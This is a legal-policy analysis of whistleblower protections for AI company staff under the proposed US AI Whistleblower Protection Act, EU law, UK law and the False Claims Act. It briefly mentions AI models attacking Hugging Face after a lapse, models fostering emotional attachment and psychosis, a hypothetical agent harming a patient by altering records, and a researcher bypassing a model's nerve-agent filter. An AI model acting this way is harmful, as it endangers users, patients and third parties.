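Legal protection for AI company employees who raise concerns now depends heavily on the state where they work. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would add a federal right that applies in every state. A companion bill, H.R. 3460, is before the House, and neither chamber has passed its version. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the bill as the first federal legislation written specifically for these employees. The two nonprofits behind the analysis, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it.

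### Who and what the bill covers

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it is not limited to safety staff or to frontier developers. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so a bank or hospital that uses AI would count.

An employee can report an *AI security vulnerability*, a security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. Leaving a leading model's weights on an unprotected server would qualify. The lapse that let OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face probably would not, because it did not help anyone acquire the models.

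She can also report an *AI violation*. This means either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or the public's health or safety.

The part about federal law is very broad. Read literally, it could cover an accountant who reports that a colleague used an AI system to prepare a fraudulent tax return. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A developer might argue that a popular chatbot is a common commercial product, but the bill's examples are products whose main function isn't AI.

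The permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, an employee can tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. The list leaves out journalists and outside assessors such as METR. State agencies may qualify, because the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency," whereas Sarbanes-Oxley specifies a "federal" one. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name state regulators and attorneys general in the bill.

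The ban on retaliation also covers the terms that apply after someone leaves. A developer could not exclude a former employee from share sales in retaliation for going to Congress. But the bill would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo just for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, because a refusal to sign is not a protected report.

### Dangers that break no law

The federal bill has no minimum number of casualties, so it could protect the safety evaluator, the marketing engineer and the self-employed tester in the earlier example. They had no clear protection in California when they reported a danger that threatened about 40 people but broke no law.

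Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who favors the bill, gives the public health example of AI models that can make users emotionally attached to them and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee who discovered this before the public did would have struggled to call it a catastrophic risk under California law, but it would count as a substantial and specific danger under the federal bill.

The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal civil servants, so courts have been interpreting them for three decades. A general warning would probably not be specific enough. The bill might not have protected Jacob Coxon, for example, if he had sent Congress his warning that AI companies were acting irresponsibly. A report that a particular model had given working instructions for a nerve agent would be much more likely to qualify. The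 two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would have been somewhere in between, depending on how clearly they described what could go wrong.

### An employer's defense in the bill's own wording

The bill protects an employee who reports a danger only if the report concerns a failure to respond to that danger appropriately, but it does not define an appropriate response. According to Gitau and colleagues, no other federal whistleblower law has this condition. They argue that an employee would have to prove that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while an employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defense.

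The bill's text only partly supports their argument. It also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she could be wrong about the company's response and still win.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives effective help with making a nerve agent. The company adds a filter, she gets past it in an hour, and the company releases the model anyway. She tells a Senate committee, and the company fires her. The company could argue that the filter was an appropriate response, but under the Act she would only have to show that she had reasonable grounds to think it wasn't. Getting past the filter in an hour would probably give her those grounds.

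The defense would work better against a first warning. Suppose she emails her manager on Monday, as soon as she sees the test result, and the company dismisses her on Friday. The company could argue that it had not had a chance to respond when she sent the email, so there was no failure for her to report. She might reply that it had already failed by scheduling the release before the tests were finished, but often there would be no such evidence. On the company's reading, the bill would protect an employee who waited until her company ignored the danger, but not one who spoke up immediately. A court might reject that reading, but the bill's wording gives the employer a serious argument.

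She could also have reasonably believed that managers were ignoring the problem while another team was fixing it, especially if the managers had kept that work from her.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, so that the bill protected any report of a substantial and specific danger. Employers could plausibly object that finding dangers is a safety team's ordinary work, so without the phrase many of its routine test reports could become protected disclosures, and a company might worry about disciplining anyone on the team. But the company could still dismiss someone for an unrelated reason if it could prove that it would have done so anyway. Congress would do better to delete the phrase, because the reports it could leave unprotected are the early ones, made when a company has the most time to fix the problem.

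### From the complaint to the court

An employee would start by filing a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure of AIR21, the aviation law, including the contributing-factor test and the employer's duty to answer with clear and convincing evidence. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Aviation employees do not have this right. It would be valuable because the department's safety agency, OSHA, is slow and seldom rules for employees.

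Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the aviation procedure gives her only 90 days to do so. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. An employee who relied on the six-year figure and waited a year to complain could lose her claim.

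The deadline for suing is also unclear. The bill bars suits filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. If the earlier deadline applied, the ten-year limit would never matter, so the sponsors may have meant the later one, as Gitau and colleagues assume.

The bill also does not say which burdens of proof apply in court, a gap that could decide cases. It specifies AIR21's burdens only for complaints at the Labor Department, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley uses the contributing-factor test in both places. An employer could argue that the bill's ban on retaliation "because of" a report requires but-for causation in court. The aircraft engineer in the earlier example would lose under that standard. A judge might well apply the Labor Department's test, which is easier for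 whistleblowers to meet, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive the rights in the bill, and an employer could not require someone to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. But the bill does not forbid contracts that mislead employees about those rights. A developer could still ask new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement that seems to rule out reports to Congress, and an employee might believe it and never speak to a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a ban on impeding or discouraging reports, modeled on SEC Rule 21F-17.

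### What a dismissed researcher could recover

Suppose a researcher earning $300,000 a year loses her job over a protected report and is out of work for 18 months before she wins her case. She would have lost $450,000 in salary, and the bill would entitle her to double that, $900,000. She would also get interest, legal costs, compensation for other losses and her old job back with the same seniority.

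She also had $2 million in unvested equity, and the bill does not mention equity. If she recovered none of it, the $900,000 would cover about 37% of her $2.45 million loss. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows a court to count unvested equity as back pay or other damages, but they found few decisions on the question, and courts have called such losses speculative. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages.

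The result would also depend on when the shares were due to vest. If they were vesting evenly over four years, $750,000 worth would have become hers during the 18 months. The other $1.25 million would depend on whether her old vesting schedule resumed when she got her job back. If she did not return, a court would have to decide whether to compensate her for shares she had not yet earned.

| How the court treats the equity | Award before interest and legal costs |
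|---|---|
| It awards nothing for the equity | $900,000 |
| It awards the $750,000 once, as compensation | $1.65 million |
| It treats the $750,000 as back pay and doubles it | $2.4 million |
| It awards the full $2 million once | $2.9 million |

These amounts hold only if the share price stays the same, which is unlikely at an AI company. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the bill state that doubled back pay includes equity. They note that median pay for engineers at Anthropic, based on employees' own reports, is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Unless the bill covers equity, it may do least for senior researchers, who often have the most equity and are best placed to see the dangers.

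### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues published these proposals in July 2026, along with several others that employers would probably resist.

Because SB 53 is a state law, an engineer who tells Congress that her company has broken it would have protection under the federal bill only if she could also point to a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a danger. The amendment would add violations of state AI laws. Companies could object that federal officials would have to interpret a growing number of state statutes, but the officials would usually need to decide only whether the employee reasonably believed the company had broken the law.

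**Penalties.** Under the bill, companies must compensate employees but face no fines. The amendment would allow fines of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organizations. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or about 55 times the researcher's doubled pay. Employers would probably say this is out of proportion to the loss of one job. Gitau and colleagues argue that smaller fines would not deter companies that spend billions of dollars a year on stock for their staff.

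They also want prison terms of up to a year for managers who knowingly and willfully retaliate, and up to five years if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Many AI safety reports would concern such a danger, so the longer maximum could apply in ordinary cases. That seems excessive, and it might make managers reluctant to dismiss, even with good reason, anyone who had raised a concern.

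**The first 90 days.** If an employer punished someone within 90 days of her report, a court would presume that the report was the reason unless the employer rebutted that presumption. California's SB 497 has a similar rule. The presumption would have helped the engineer who lost her job three weeks after her email, because timing alone may not prove her case under the present bill. An employer could object that a poor performer might file a report just to gain three months of protection, but records of poor work from before the report should usually defeat that tactic. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days to punish someone.

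Withdrawing or declining to renew a worker's visa petition because she made a report would count as retaliation. If she credibly showed that she had lost her immigration status this way, or was about to, the Department of Homeland Security would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint was pending. Employers might say this rewards weak complaints, and Congress may be reluctant to put an immigration provision in an employment bill. Without one, though, a complaint procedure that gives the government 180 days is little help to a worker who has 60 days to find a new sponsor.

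Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to protect an employee's job while her case continues, and they say the current bill offers relief only after she wins. They overlook part of the aviation procedure, under which the Labor Department must order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. Their proposal would still help because OSHA makes few such findings.

**Public disclosure.** The amendment would protect an employee who went public after officials or managers failed to act within a reasonable time. It would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that reporting it through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. Employees still could not make classified information public.

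Gitau and colleagues present going public as an alternative when the normal channels have failed or are too risky. But an employee would have to meet only one of the conditions, so someone who reasonably feared retaliation could go to a journalist first. Employers would have good grounds to object, since fear of retaliation is common. Congress could limit the exception for going public to imminent dangers and to reports that officials have already had time to consider.

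Employers will probably worry most about trade secrets, even without this amendment. Gantt thinks the bill already protects companies' legitimate interests. The bill does limit who may receive a report, but the permitted recipients include every member of Congress, who can reveal a secret in debate without risking a lawsuit. A company might reasonably ask for rules on how congressional offices handle technical material.

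### Preemption and the rival federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention state law, so state protections would most likely continue alongside it. Other federal AI bills could weaken those protections through *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, even if the bills never mention whistleblowers.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would preempt SB 53, among other state laws. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks to the government within 72 hours. The roundup describes the bill's main provisions and mentions no protections for employees, including those who report the same risks.

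If the draft displaced all of SB 53, a safety evaluator in California would lose her clearest state protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law, as well as her right to an anonymous reporting channel. If it displaced only the disclosure duties, employees would keep these protections but have fewer violations to report. A false statement about catastrophic risk might no longer break state law, so California's general whistleblower statute might not cover a report about it. That statute also covers violations of federal law, so binding federal duties could fill the gap if they were as broad as the state's. Anthropic has said it will revise the preemption language and reconsider the draft's risk thresholds.

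The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote, would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. Press accounts of the bill do not mention whistleblower protections. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill came from a broader draft that would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would spare general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. It does not list employment laws among these exceptions, but a general whistleblower law would probably survive because it does not regulate how anyone builds a model.

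Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by November, Trahan was reworking the bill to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. That version would be safer for whistleblowers, because if the federal law contained no employee protections, it would be hard to argue that a state's protections were less stringent.

Congress could also pass the two bills together. A developer that broke the FRONTIER Act's rules would then violate federal law, and an employee in any state could report it under the whistleblower act. A coalition of whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill and opposed federal preemption in a December 2025 letter listed by Gitau and colleagues.

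### The bill's position in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action in June 2026.

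In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains that this procedure is quick but a single senator can block it. Senators from both parties blocked one another's bills this way in the last week before the recess. Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on November 5, so his attempt did not succeed, but the article does not say who, if anyone, objected. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

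Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It could pass as part of a larger package. Obernolte, who also co-sponsors the House whistleblower bill, said in September that several AI measures could be combined for a floor vote in December.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so they will decide which bills the committees take up. With 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If the bill's three original Republican sponsors all remain in the Senate and still support it, they would bring the total to 59. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, but he might accept this bill more readily than compulsory audits because it would not restrict how companies build or release their models.

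## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), already contains a conditional right to go public, like the one Gitau and colleagues want Congress to create. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so an employee relies mainly on her country's law. That law may give her more protection than the directive but should not give her less.

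### How the directive works

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers. It also protects anyone who helps them report, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. The self-employed tester in the earlier example has no protection in California, but the directive would protect her if she reported a breach.

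The directive also protects organizations that the whistleblower owns or works for, and it counts early termination of a contract as retaliation. If someone at an outside assessor reported a developer, the developer could not lawfully punish the assessor by ending its contract. SB 53 has no such rule.

The directive protects a report only if it concerns a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection or data protection. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it complies with the wording. Reports of a danger that no EU rule addresses are not covered, however serious the danger. The whistleblower also needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it.

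A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within another three months. Authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days, with few exceptions, and have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

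She can go to the press or the public, with protection, in any of these situations:

- She told an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- She reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

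The first condition may not be met if an authority replies after three months that it is still investigating. A court might consider that appropriate action, so she would go public at her own risk. American reformers disagree about copying this part of the directive. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) advises against it because it would be unprecedented in the United States, though the guide comes from the same two nonprofits as Gitau and colleagues' proposal.

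Under the directive, a worker who suffers harm at work after making a report has to prove only the report and the harm. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action. The aircraft engineer dismissed three weeks after her email would not have to show that the email contributed to the decision, which American aviation law would require. However, the directive sets no standard for how convincing the employer's proof must be, while the American law requires clear and convincing evidence.

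The forms of retaliation listed in the directive include industry-wide blacklisting, bad references and damage to a whistleblower's reputation on social media. No contract, including an arbitration agreement, can waive the rights the directive grants. A whistleblower who reasonably believed a disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach is not liable under a confidentiality agreement, even if she disclosed trade secrets. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

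### What changed on August 2, 2026

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. An employee who reports that a developer skipped a risk assessment required by the act no longer has to fit her report into another field of law to be protected.

Before then, she had protection only if the problem also fell under a law the directive already covered. A report that a chatbot had leaked personal data would probably have qualified under privacy law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act was a product safety law. But the European Commission warned that employees who broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act were not yet protected against retaliation, according to Creatives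 Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, did not change Article 87, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It did change which breaches can be reported. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, so failing to meet them is not yet a breach. It also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Breaches of the ban became reportable when it took effect on December 2, 2026.

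The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that make *general-purpose AI models*, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks. But companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Protection is less certain for reports about models that a company uses only in-house. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. In a 2025 guide, Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether the directive would protect a report about risks solely from internal use. If an employee in Europe had warned about the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, her employer might have argued that the AI Act did not cover the test. Koivula and Koch also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. An employee in one of those countries would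 have a good argument that Article 87 protects her anyway, because it is part of an EU regulation and applies directly, but she might have to make that argument in court.

### Reporting to the European AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a company the office supervises can use it. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

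According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and then give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI advised on the tool's policies and says it cannot verify how well they work. Anonymous reporting also offers little protection to a whistleblower who attaches a document that only four people saw.

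The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. People outside the EU may also use the tool, but they generally lack that protection. For an engineer in San Francisco, SB 53's list of permitted recipients also includes no foreign regulator.

The AI Office can do much more with a report than California's emergency office, which has no power to inspect a developer. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for the original breach or for a misleading answer. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum is €150 million,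 compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The Omnibus (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) gave officials new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most developers' chatbots. Officials can enter the company's premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. They could use an employee's report to decide which records to copy. But they can enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers have their main offices in California.

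### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter is weak on employee reports. It asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture" and gives examples, such as telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about serious risks. Because these are only examples, a company could probably leave one out and still comply with the code.

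The code is firmer about outside evaluators. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt from this outside testing if it can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption could become a loophole if a company offers terms that no good evaluator would accept.

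Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with almost nothing removed. The public may get only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers publish the main documents and send the state few others. An employee in Europe who knows that a model report is false can therefore tell the AI Office, but may have no false public statement to point to.

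The AI Office can monitor whether signatories follow the code, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The code itself creates no separate penalties.

### How well the directive has worked

Member states had until December 2021 to pass the necessary laws, and most were late. All 27 have now done so, but none fully complies with the directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission has taken countries to court for missing the deadline, and some have paid large fines. As of April 2026, it had not taken enforcement action over the content of the laws.

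In 2024 the European Commission found weaknesses in the range of reports that national laws covered, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation, according to a summary by JD Supra. The Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group, found that some countries protect people only if they report to their own institution first, although the directive lets them choose whether to do so. It also found gaps in the burden of proof, temporary relief, legal aid and compensation (Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*). The burden-of-proof rule, which makes the employer justify a dismissal, is the directive's greatest advantage over American law, so a country that has weakened it has removed much of the directive's benefit.

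The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, was somewhat more positive after visiting five countries. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* credits the directive with clearer rules and stronger reporting channels, but finds major gaps in practice. Many of the people the committee consulted thought the directive protected too few kinds of reports, and the committee warned that limiting protection to certain areas of EU law may create uncertainty and discourage reporting. An employee of an AI developer faces this uncertainty when she cannot tell whether a danger breaches the AI Act.

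None of these evaluations shows how often employees win retaliation claims. The directive calls for national figures on reports, investigations and money recovered, but not on these claims, so Europe has no equivalent of OSHA's figures. The Commission was supposed to report on the directive's effects by December 2025, but it was still collecting answers to a questionnaire in April 2026. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, Nowers and Terracol (2026) warn that revising the directive could also make it worse.

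### The British model

The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. British workers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which lets them bring a claim to an employment tribunal, a specialist court for workplace disputes.

The act covers reports of crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, environmental damage and dangers to anyone's health or safety, as well as attempts to conceal any of these. The worker must reasonably believe that her information shows one of them and that the report is in the public interest. A danger to a single person is enough, even if it breaks no law. Britain would therefore give clear protection to the safety evaluator and the marketing engineer, who lacked it in California when they reported a danger to 40 people. The act also covers agency staff and some contractors, but not people who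 are genuinely in business for themselves.

The conditions for protection are easiest to meet when a worker reports to her employer. If she reports to a regulator on an official list, she must be somewhat more confident that the information is true. A worker who tells anyone else, including a journalist, must usually also show that the disclosure was reasonable and that she had already told her employer or a listed regulator, or had a good reason not to. A contract cannot prevent a report that the act protects.

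In the United Kingdom, an employee who is dismissed has to show that her disclosure was the main reason. This is harder than meeting the American contributing-factor test, and there is no general presumption of retaliation like the directive's. For lesser harm, such as a demotion, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer's decision, and the employer has to explain why it acted.

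Compensation has no upper limit, which is valuable to someone who has lost equity in an AI company. An employee can also ask for *interim relief* within seven days of her dismissal. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can order the company to take her back or keep paying her until the case ends. Few people can find a lawyer and assemble their evidence in a week, so interim relief mostly helps employees who prepared before they were dismissed.

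The Employment Rights Act 2025 made modest changes. It added sexual harassment to the listed subjects from April 2026 and provided for a longer usual deadline for tribunal claims, six months instead of three, which the government planned to start no earlier than October 2026. Campaigners had also wanted the act to require employers to investigate reports and to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but it does neither.

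### A concealed incident, reported from London

Suppose an American developer sells an AI agent to hospitals in France. The agent changes a patient's medication record, and the patient is seriously harmed. The developer fixes the fault but records the error as the hospital's. An analyst in the developer's London office, whose contract is with the British subsidiary, finds logs showing that managers knew the agent was responsible.

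The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the code of practice, the first report of such harm is due within 15 days. If the developer's model is in that group, its failure to report is probably a breach.

The analyst can send the logs from London through the AI Office's tool. The office can then demand the developer's records and compare them with the analyst's logs. If the developer repeats the false account, it risks a fine for that too. The European system may therefore handle the incident well.

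The directive probably would not protect her job. AIWI says it protects people whose contracts come under EU law, and hers comes under English law. A colleague with the same logs and a French contract would benefit from the presumption of retaliation. Koivula and Koch think that a person working outside the EU under an EU employment contract would also be protected, so two people at neighboring desks in London could have different rights.

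The analyst has to rely on the British act. It covers the danger to patients and, because it extends to breaches of foreign law, the failure to report to the AI Office. But the AI Office is a foreign body and is unlikely to count as a listed regulator, so a report to it would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to reports to journalists. She would be safer if she told her manager first, in writing, and went to the AI Office only if the company did nothing. Her French colleague could go to the AI Office first without losing protection. Telling the manager first gives the developer a chance to correct its account, but also time to alter the logs.

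If the company dismisses her and blames missed deadlines, she has seven days to ask for interim relief. Her written report and a good recent review might be enough to keep her salary coming. But if the tribunal finds that the deadlines were the main reason for the dismissal and the report a lesser one, she will lose the dismissal claim, even if the AI Office has fined the developer for the incident she revealed.

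## Rewards and lawsuits on the government's behalf

Even if the analyst in London wins her case, British law will only compensate her for what she lost. Two American laws also pay people for the information itself. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward program, a person whose tip leads to a successful case receives a share of what the agency collects. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind, and someone who reports a very serious danger may earn nothing under either one.

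### How a qui tam suit works

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or knowingly fails to pay money owed to the government. Violators must pay three times what the government lost (treble damages), plus civil penalties. In 1986 Senator Chuck Grassley, who now sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, led an effort in Congress to give private people more incentive to sue.

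Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, sets out the procedure. The person suing files her complaint under seal, which keeps it from the public and the company. The seal lasts 60 days, though a court can extend it for good cause. In that time the government investigates and decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, she can continue alone, but the government may still join later for good cause. It can also ask the court to dismiss the suit over her objection, as long as she has had the chance of a hearing.

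If the suit succeeds, she typically receives 15% to 25% of the money under the act when the government joins, and 25% to 30% when she has to pursue the case herself.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion, the most in any year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Private people filed 1,297 qui tam suits, up from the previous record of 980. Qui tam suits, including those filed in earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the total.

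Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that six cases accounted for nearly 60% of the year's record recoveries. The companies were appealing judgments in three of the six, worth more than $2.8 billion in total, so the government may never collect some of that money. More than $2.2 billion came from suits that the government had declined to join. A refusal to join is therefore poor evidence that a suit is worthless, although the appeals could weaken that conclusion.

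About five-sixths of the $6.8 billion came from health care. The Justice Department also pursued contractors who knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements. Those cases may be the closest precedent for a developer that breaks a safety promise in a federal contract, because in both situations the government gets the product but not the precaution it paid for.

### When the government ends the suit

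Brook Jackson's case shows how much control the government keeps over lawsuits brought on its behalf. In September 2020 Ventavia, which ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Jackson as a regional director. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were departing from the trial's rules, and recommended that they stop enrolling patients until they had fixed the problems. After about two weeks she reported the problems to the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit."

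Jackson sued Pfizer, Ventavia and another contractor in January 2021. She argued that regulators would not have authorized the vaccine if they had known about the misconduct, so the government had bought the doses because of a fraud. The government at first declined to join the suit, and later asked to join only so that it could end it. It argued that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that the case would burden federal agencies with demands for documents and testimony. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case before trial. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026.

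Jackson's job was much like that of an outside tester of AI models, because she worked for a contractor that checked another company's product before the government bought it. Her allegations may have been as weak as the government said, but not all of the government's reasons concerned their merit. An agency that relied on a developer's model for military work might also want to avoid a long public dispute about how the developer had tested it.

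The courts also dismissed Jackson's claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her. The act protects employees who try to stop false claims for government money, and the trial court found that she had not adequately alleged either that she had tried to do so or that Ventavia knew about it. An AI evaluator who wants this protection would be wise to report that the company is deceiving the government, not only that someone ran a test badly.

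### A $50 million contract

Suppose a federal agency agrees to pay a developer $50 million to use a model. The contract requires the developer to complete a biological test with the model's safeguards off. The developer stops the test early, certifies that it has finished and collects the full price. A safety evaluator who has the test records files a qui tam suit.

Her reward would depend mostly on how much the court thinks the government lost. The calculation here assumes that the developer knew the certificate was false, that the certificate mattered to the agency's decision to pay, and that the developer pays everything the court orders. It leaves out civil penalties and legal fees.

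| What the court finds | Government's loss | Treble damages | Evaluator's share (15% to 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency would not have bought the model and got nothing of value from it | $50 million | $150 million | $22.5 million to $45 million |
| The model was worth $40 million without the completed test | $10 million | $30 million | $4.5 million to $9 million |
| The model was worth the full price anyway | None | None | None |

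The developer would argue that the agency used the model every day for a year and got what it paid for. The evaluator would reply that the agency had paid for a tested model. If the model worked well and never hurt anyone, a court might be reluctant to treat it as worthless, so the highest of the three figures is probably the least likely.

On a $10 million loss, she would receive up to $7.5 million if the government joined the case and at least that much if she won alone. If she sued alone, she would have to pay for the case or find a lawyer willing to wait for payment, and she would have no help from federal investigators. The developer might pay less than treble damages if it reported the problem itself and cooperated, because the Justice Department gives credit for that.

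Her reward is based on three times the federal government's loss, so it has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Even if the unfinished test would have shown that the model could help someone kill thousands of people, her share would be the same unless that finding changed what the model was worth to the agency. If the developer had sold the model only to private companies, she would get nothing, because the government would have lost no money.

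### The challenge to qui tam suits

The case that put these lawsuits in doubt began in 2019. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, accused her employer and several other companies of making Medicare patients look sicker than they were, which raised the government's payments. The companies argued that the Constitution does not allow a private person to enforce federal law in this way.

Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed with them on September 30, 2024. She held that someone who brings a qui tam suit has enough power to count as an officer of the United States, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers. Mizelle wrote that Zafirov had instead "appointed herself," according to Epstein Becker Green's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality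 of the False Claims Act*. No court had ruled this way before. Companies across the country copied the argument, but nearly every other judge who considered it rejected it.

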